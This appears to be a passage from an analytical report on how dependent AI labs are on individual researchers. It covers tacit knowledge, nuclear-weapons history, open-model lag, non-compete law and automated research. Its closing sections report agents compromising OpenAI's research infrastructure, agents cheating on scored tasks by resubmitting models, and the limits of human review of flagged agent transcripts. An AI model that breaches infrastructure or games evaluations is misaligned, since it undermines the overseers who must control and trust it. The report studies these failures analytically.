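Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything, and one of the Canadians said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins (2001) listed such "concealed knowledge" as one of at least five kinds that scientists pass on through personal contact. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, object more generally that economists use "tacit" too loosely. Much of what people call tacit is knowledge that they could write down but haven't had a good enough reason to. A lab can fix that by paying people to keep better notes, but this wouldn't help with skills that nobody can put into words.

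The study is also small, and it doesn't show that personal contact is the only way to learn. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Collins also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers. An American team that set out to follow it still telephoned its authors first and changed the electrode material after the call.

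### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if designers stopped training successors. They interviewed American designers and compared the histories of national programmes. A version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives these dates:

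| Country | Help from an earlier programme | Start to first atomic test | First atomic to first hydrogen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942–1945 | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | Detailed documents from a spy | 1945–1949 | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | 1947–1952 | 5 years |
| France | No known design help | 1955–1960 | 8 years |
| China | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | About 1955–1964 | 3 years |

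The Soviet team tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from a diagram and description supplied by the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said his staff still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They struggled most with practical engineering, such as casting large blocks of explosive and setting them off at the same instant. Officials questioned why Khariton needed as many as 70 people for his design centre, but he eventually needed many times that number.

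Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and they helped compile a manual from memory. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The British also never found a way to cast the explosive blocks to exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

These histories are weaker evidence than the laser study that personal contact works better than documents. Britain had experienced people and took five years, while the Soviet Union had only documents and took four. But Stalin gave his programme top priority, whereas the British one had trouble getting skilled staff released from other work. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates don't show how long the design alone took, a problem MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. They also note that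 the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which suggests that a determined team can eventually fill the gaps in a written account.

Three of the four later programmes moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. By then each had an experienced team that knew a hydrogen bomb was possible. Similarly, after OpenAI released o1, rival labs knew that reasoning models were possible.

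In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs to design one from public information. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment". The physicists produced a credible design, so public documents were apparently enough to teach them the principles. But the experiment did not show whether they could have built the bomb, because they worked only on paper and never had to cast the explosives or handle the plutonium.

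Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't stop altogether. The need for tacit knowledge therefore lengthens replacement time, and the delay can be long. American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of judgement.

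Old records can also lose their value as the people who understood them retire. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes how the remaining scientists tried to train successors to maintain weapons they couldn't test and to work out how to use data that had been in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s.

### When a skill becomes a product

People need less individual skill once somebody has built it into equipment. Dennis writes that in the early days of PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now a laboratory buys a PCR machine, and a new user only has to learn how to operate it. Similarly, two Canadian companies were soon making TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own.

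Published software has also reduced the need for individual know-how in reproducing older AI models. OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, when few organisations could have done so. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a comparable model in 24 hours on one rented machine for $672, and published the code. Better chips account for part of the low cost, but a student can now run the code without meeting anyone from OpenAI.

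Buying equipment doesn't always make up for missing know-how. By 1991 Iraq had bought furnaces, a press for shaping explosives and software for its nuclear programme, and its scientists had searched the published literature thoroughly. They still had no workable bomb, partly because Iraq lacked skilled staff and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor ten years earlier. Frontier AI labs have an additional difficulty because nobody has had time to turn their newest methods into standard tools.

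### How quickly organisations forget

Organisations can also lose know-how when they stop using it. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, examined the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In their model, a shipyard's stock of knowledge K in month t is:

**Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ**

Here qₜ is the amount the yard built that month, which stands for new experience, and λ is the fraction of last month's knowledge that survives. If λ is 1, the yard forgets nothing and its knowledge equals its total output to date. Argote and colleagues' results pointed to a λ of about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would lose half of its knowledge in under two and a half months and have about 3% left after a year (0.75¹² ≈ 0.032).

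A yard with steady output would also stop accumulating knowledge. Its stock would level off at q/(1 − λ), or 4q, so after years of work it could draw on only four months' worth of experience.

The 3% figure measures knowledge, not output. Suppose each doubling of knowledge makes workers 20% more productive. If knowledge fell to 3% of its earlier level, it would have halved about five times, leaving workers about 40% as productive as before.

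The estimate is doubtful. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) reanalyzed the case using better data from the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting, and possibly none. Small differences in λ compound, so a λ of 0.98 would leave 78% of the knowledge after a year instead of 3%. Nobody has estimated λ for an AI lab, whose staff may forget at a very different rate from shipbuilders.

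Many workers left the shipyards during the war and many new ones arrived, but Argote and colleagues found no sign that this turnover reduced productivity. Most of the jobs were probably standardised enough for a newcomer to learn quickly. Argote and colleagues also found that yards which opened later started out more productive than the earliest ones had, but once a yard was running, it didn't seem to benefit from what the others learned.

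By contrast, inventors who lost a partner had 15% fewer patents eight years later. The difference is probably that a shipyard could put its methods into plans and routines, while the inventors had to come up with something new each time. An AI lab does both kinds of work, so good routines should make it easier to replace the engineers who run its standard training software than the people who choose its research direction.

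### What a full training record contains

Several AI developers have published far more about their work than any laser laboratory did. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how its staff built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. At Marin, researchers describe each experiment publicly before they run it, so failed experiments are recorded too.

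| Part of the record | Example | What a reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | Ai2 released the text used to train OLMo 3 and the proportions of each source | Whether the same mixture suits a larger model |
| Code and settings | Hugging Face published its training software and the settings for SmolLM3 | How to make them run well on other hardware |
| Failed runs | Marin's log includes the changes that didn't stop its loss spikes | Which failures would happen again elsewhere |
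| Instability fixes | Ai2's report on OLMo 2, the previous version, explains several, including QK-Norm | Whether a new run needs them |
| Evaluation | Ai2 published the code for its tests | Whether a better score on a small model will hold for a large one |

A good record can help a team find mistakes that nobody remembers making. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on about a trillion tokens (pieces of text) when its staff noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller, older one had at the same stage. They knew exactly how they had trained the older model, so they could test what had changed. The fault was that the new software, which split the model between chips, started each part from the same random numbers instead of different ones. The team fixed it and restarted the training, discarding about a tenth of the planned run.

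The playbook also shows how much work is missing from a report that describes only the final run. Hugging Face's small experiments and debugging used more than half as much computing time as the main run of SmolLM3. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model (2024) puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. Researchers learn from those experiments which ideas to drop. DeepSeek's report on R1 does briefly describe two approaches that failed. DeepSeek has released the finished models but not their training data.

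Even in the fullest records, researchers rarely explain why they thought an experiment was worth running, or why they ignored a warning sign that turned out to be harmless. Readers may also fail to use recorded information, as when Marin's team left out QK-Norm. A log with thousands of entries is hard for a newcomer to search, although AI agents may make that easier.

A successor inside a frontier lab should have an easier time than an outsider, because she can read private logs, run the original code on the original chips and ask the people who are still there. Public sources can't show how well the labs keep their internal records.

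### Whether outsiders have reproduced the results

Repeating a large training run from scratch is a poor use of money for most groups. Ai2 put the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at about $2.75 million, and an exact repeat would produce a model anyone can already download. Most researchers therefore reuse parts of a recipe or repeat it on a smaller scale.

The R1 report describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. The model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, applied DeepSeek's published method to the same base model and got only 30%. *DAPO*, the paper they published two months after the R1 report, explains what they changed. Among other changes, they penalised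 long answers more gradually and skipped problems that the model always got right or always got wrong. With all the changes, the model reached 50% after half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

As with the laser, ByteDance's skilled team could not immediately reproduce the original result from the published account. But it worked out the rest through its own experiments, in weeks rather than years. It could do this because it had plenty of chips and experienced staff, and because it could quickly tell from a mathematics score whether a change had helped. Yu and colleagues released their code and data, which should save the next team most of that work.

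Hugging Face's Open R1 project took an easier route by training a 7-billion-parameter model on answers written by R1. The result roughly matched a small model that DeepSeek had made the same way. This confirms that the method works, but it requires R1 to exist already.

Other teams have built on open recipes without trying to repeat them exactly. Marin used data that Ai2 had prepared for the final stage of its own training. Marin's team reported that the finished model did better overall than Ai2's OLMo 2 model of the same size. The team could do this without hiring the people who had prepared the data.

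### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed AI models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is another indication of how fast know-how spreads. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag was three months.

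The answer depends on the test:

| Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 3.4 months for one leading model |
| Photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's index of cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The June figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which compares the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with the first closed model to reach its score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the furniture and cyber results. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from hosting companies running open models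 badly. Epoch's index includes some private tests, so the correction may not apply to it in full, but if it did, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

The lag between closed and open models used to be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on one set of tests. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, although it didn't fully catch up.

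The lag is only a rough guide to how fast know-how spreads, because open developers can catch up without learning how the leaders did it, or can know how and still be behind:

- **Hiring.** A lab can recruit people who have done the work elsewhere. About a quarter of the authors whom Zegart and Johnston traced from DeepSeek's first five papers had spent time at an American institution, so DeepSeek's progress can't all be credited to published papers.
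- **Distillation.** A developer can train its model on another model's answers, as Open R1 did. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation can raise a model's scores without teaching the developer how to build the original.
- **Computing power.** If a lab understands a new method after one month but needs three more to find the chips and train a model, its lag is four months. Most leading open models come from China, where American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips.

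Hiring and distillation make know-how seem to spread through records faster than it does, while a shortage of chips makes it seem to spread more slowly. There is no good estimate of the size of each effect. Closed labs also use some models internally before releasing them, so their real lead is probably longer than the gap between public releases.

For a country or the world, it may not matter much how the know-how spread. If other labs can match a closed model within four to eight months, its builders are soon not the only people who can do the work. But a developer that catches up by distillation still depends on others to build the next model first. If the leading teams disappeared, that developer would have nothing new to copy, and the teams would be harder to replace than the short lag suggests.

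### What a researcher can legally take to a new job

Since some know-how spreads only when people move, employment law affects how long a lab can keep it. California voids nearly all non-compete agreements, including those signed in other states. The main exception is for people who sell a business. Many other states enforce non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

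In Britain, courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than necessary. An employer can also put someone on garden leave, which means they serve their notice period at home on full pay. In November 2025 the government began consulting on whether to limit non-competes or ban them.

A year's delay, the longest reported at Google DeepMind, sets the field back more than an ordinary move does. The researcher in the first example makes her lab 10% faster. If she would do the same for her new employer, that lab loses 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months of progress while she is kept at home for a year. Her old lab gains only because its competitor is slower and her knowledge is a year out of date when she arrives.

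Researchers in California still can't take trade secrets to a new employer. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. General skill isn't a trade secret, so a researcher may use her sense of which experiments are promising but not her former employer's data recipe. Skill and secrets are hard to separate when she has memorised the recipe, or when she knows from a failed experiment at her old lab what not to try at the new one.

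Recent court cases have mostly been about files, which are much easier to trace than what people remember:

- **Linwei Ding.** In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while involved with companies in China.
- **xAI and Xuechen Li.** xAI sued Li, one of its former engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that he copied files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI.
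- **xAI and OpenAI.** In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired xAI staff to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't plausibly allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a new version.

The OpenAI ruling suggests that hiring several people from a competitor isn't enough to support a claim, even if some of them took files. That leaves labs with little legal protection against losing tacit knowledge. They have more protection for what they write down, but written knowledge is easier to steal. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but not the skills of the people who made it. A lab can reduce the risk of theft by limiting who can read its most valuable records, but then fewer people will be ready to take over when someone leaves.

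## How far automated research replaces researchers

A good record shortens a successor's training, but somebody still has to read it and do the work. At the leading labs, AI agents now do much of that work. An agent is a model that writes code, runs programs and acts on the results, often for hours at a time. Whether agents make a lab less reliant on its researchers depends on which parts of a project the agents can do and how hard it is to find people for the rest.

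### What agents do at each stage

Agents do the most work at the building stage. In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers used them mainly to write research and infrastructure code, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By August researchers used agents more for every kind of task, especially technical help and monitoring runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, since an engineer with an agent may write longer programs.

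When experiments fail, agents now give researchers some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for troubleshooting, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another human-run channel. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it is relevant to how much research depends on individuals, because an engineer who knows why a system keeps failing can be very hard to replace. Agents can't yet fill that role completely. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

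Agents can also reproduce published results without the author's help if the record is complete. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. ByteDance faced a harder task in reproducing DeepSeek-R1 because the published account left out important details.

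People still make most research decisions. High-level planning is a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, though this measure somewhat understates their planning because a decision takes fewer words than a program. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and reports that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. AI systems seem weakest at designing convincing experiments and interpreting the results, but the evidence for that comes from outside the labs.

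### The labs' own measures

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The definition allows a lot of human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But somebody had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That figure leaves out tasks that agents failed even with help.

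By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends six hours fixing a serious bug.

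Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports these results for August 2026:

| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works without a human | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
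| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less, or nothing | Under 10% |

"Leads" therefore overstates AI's role somewhat, since a person still chooses the task and supervises it. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Such records can show how people worked, but they are a poor guide to the quality of the work. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

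Neither lab's measure shows how much AI speeds up research. Estimates of that have mostly come from asking staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and one at Anthropic in which the estimate was about four times. They think the second figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In METR's experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

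### An open question and a scored one

Two trials in the summer of 2026 tested agents on research, with very different results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were not public. They had six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for chips to write a paper on each question. The human authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

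They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents went wrong when those ideas ran into problems.

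The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The second agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no such detector could work, which one author called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

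Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. However, repeating the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same faults, so the result probably isn't due to one badly configured system. The result may not hold for newer models, which they plan to test.

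In the other trial, agents had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents at a time, again running Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model to score better on public tests of one behaviour. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours.

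The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. The improvements also carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts. On three behaviours, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general ability, so any improvement by the agents that avoided such damage would have won. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Repeated attempts have become cheap, though, as an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

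Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from human direction. They started thirty runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own in another thirty, and the two sets did about equally well. Background reading seemed to matter more. When they removed the literature review that agents normally read first, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%, though this was a single run.

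The trials don't contradict each other, because they set different kinds of task. Chen and colleagues' agents found out within about an hour whether an idea had worked, so a bad starting point wasted little time. People had already done the difficult part by deciding what to measure and building tests that were hard to cheat. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score and had to judge for themselves whether their evidence was good enough. A lab therefore needs fewer people with good research judgement wherever it can turn a question into a reliable score, but it still needs people to design the score.

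### The bottleneck formula

Suppose agents speed up a share f of a project by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes 1 − f for the unchanged part and f/s for the faster part. So:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a project that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole project can speed up. If agents make 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. The part that people still do grows from 20% of the elapsed time to 71% (0.2/0.28). Even if agents did their share instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

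Automating research changes which departures hurt a project most. For example, a research lead might spend 20 days of a 100-day project choosing and interpreting experiments, and engineers might spend the other 80 days building. If agents make the building ten times faster, it takes 8 days, and the lead's work takes up 20 of the project's 28 days.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Normal length | 100 days | 28 days |
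| New research lead takes 50% longer over her part | 110 days (10% slower) | 38 days (36% slower) |
| New engineers take 50% longer over their part | 140 days (40% slower) | 32 days (14% slower) |

Losing the research lead now matters more to the lab than losing the engineers, though it used to matter less. If agents could also do the lead's work, the lab would depend less on both the lead and the engineers.

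The number of people the lab needs depends on how many projects its chips can support. If it has only enough chips for the same number of projects, each needs at most 28 days of human work instead of 100, so the lab can manage with far fewer staff. If it can run 3.6 times as many projects, there is enough work for everyone, but 71% of it is now the kind the research lead does. Engineers who can't do that work may still lose their jobs while the lab competes harder for people who can. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans keep control of direction, so each person would on average account for the output of at least 100 people today.

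At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. So the scarce person may be a careful engineer who can tell whether a change is safe to merge, rather than the person with the best ideas.

Anthropic's 26% can't simply go into the formula as f, because the index doesn't measure time saved. But suppose the work Claude leads goes ten times faster, the 64% on which it collaborates goes twice as fast, and the other 10% doesn't change. Research would then go about 2.2 times faster (1/0.446). The collaborative work would take up most of the remaining time, so the speedup there matters more than the 26%.

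The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. But a researcher with several projects can read one result while agents work on the others. Until she has no time left, this lets a lab finish more projects, even when each one still has to wait for her.

### Whether computing power can replace people

Agents don't make a training experiment finish sooner, so compute can become the bottleneck too. How much that limits a lab depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. A common way to combine them, if the two start out equally important, is:

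**output = (½Lʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ**

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. At σ = 0.5, this is the bottleneck formula with f = 0.5.

| σ | Ten times the research labour, same compute | Half the research labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 50% less output |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 33% less |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 29% less |
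| 2 | 4.3 times | 27% less |

How much a lab gains from a large number of agents depends heavily on σ, but how much it loses when half of its researchers leave and nothing replaces them depends on σ much less.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how readily labs can substitute compute for labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggests that labs can do so readily. When they assume that experiments must grow with the largest models, compute and labour look like complements. The result depends on this assumption, which can't be tested with their data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice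 the compute or both.

Those data also end before agents did much research. A lab can now add research labour by using compute to run more agents, which is a different kind of substitution from running larger experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues think spending on agents is probably still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments. At the prices outside customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of agent time a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth each use more than $7,000 a day, which would be $1.75 million a year. A university that hires an equally good researcher can't easily match that spending on agents.

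### Whether progress could speed up without more researchers

If better AI made research so much faster that each generation of models arrived sooner than the last, a lab could keep accelerating without hiring anyone. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this to 1.
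- **The effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities.** They estimate this at about 6.5, measured in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the unknown, x.

The acceleration sustains itself if 1 × x × 6.5 is greater than 1, where x is the fractional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

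The estimate of the actual value starts from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefits of AI coding tools were still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087), a little over half of what the acceleration requires. Reaching the threshold would take about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

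The calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every part of development is counted. Replacing the threefold figure with this one, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if the true productivity gain is only twofold, the result is about 4% a point, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's effect on research to keep growing.

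The model holds the number of researchers constant, so even a result above the threshold doesn't imply that a lab could do without them. The acceleration might also stall if agents improve only the parts of training that are easy to check. For example, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. After that, progress depends on parts of training where agents may help less.

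### Whether AI helps the best researchers most

If AI helps leading researchers more than others, it will make research more dependent on them. The best-known evidence that it does was a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He claimed that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the top scientists at a materials company while doing little for the bottom third. The paper is not reliable evidence, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for it to be withdrawn.

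The better evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support staff and found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced most and the best hardly at all. Support staff answer many similar questions, so the assistant could pass on what the best of them already did. An AI researcher working on a new problem has fewer good examples to copy. The heaviest users at OpenAI spend over ten times as much as the median user, but they may have different jobs or waste more. Chen and colleagues found that expert ideas didn't improve agents' results, which suggests that expertise adds little on tasks with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that a person with good judgement could add a great deal on open questions, although they didn't test people and agents working together.

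### Model access, pauses and supervisors

A lab whose agents do most of the building depends on access to a good model, which the model's owner can withdraw or limit. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to a university keeps her judgement but may lose access to the model that helped her most.

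OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what happens when a lab loses the use of its best model. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that total chip use in that work fell by only about 2%.

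Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips. OpenAI counted chips, not results, so its count doesn't show whether they made as much progress, and experiments on an older model may be worth less. Their continued use of the chips does suggest that compute was harder to do without than any one model.

OpenAI's September pause was potentially more disruptive for automated research, because it covered tool use by the company's most capable models. An agent without tools can still suggest an experiment, but it can't edit the code or start the run. Researchers could use weaker agents or do the work themselves, but the August figures don't measure how much either would slow them down. A single security decision can stop thousands of agents at once, whereas a lab's staff rarely all resign in the same week. A lab that has let its engineering staff shrink would have few people to take over.

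Agents also need people to check them. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 a week reached a human, according to Raj. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

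*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when research has no clear test of success, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. A lab doing such research would depend heavily on the few people able to find those errors. It could also have trouble replacing them if researchers learn to spot bad results partly by doing the engineering that agents now do for them.
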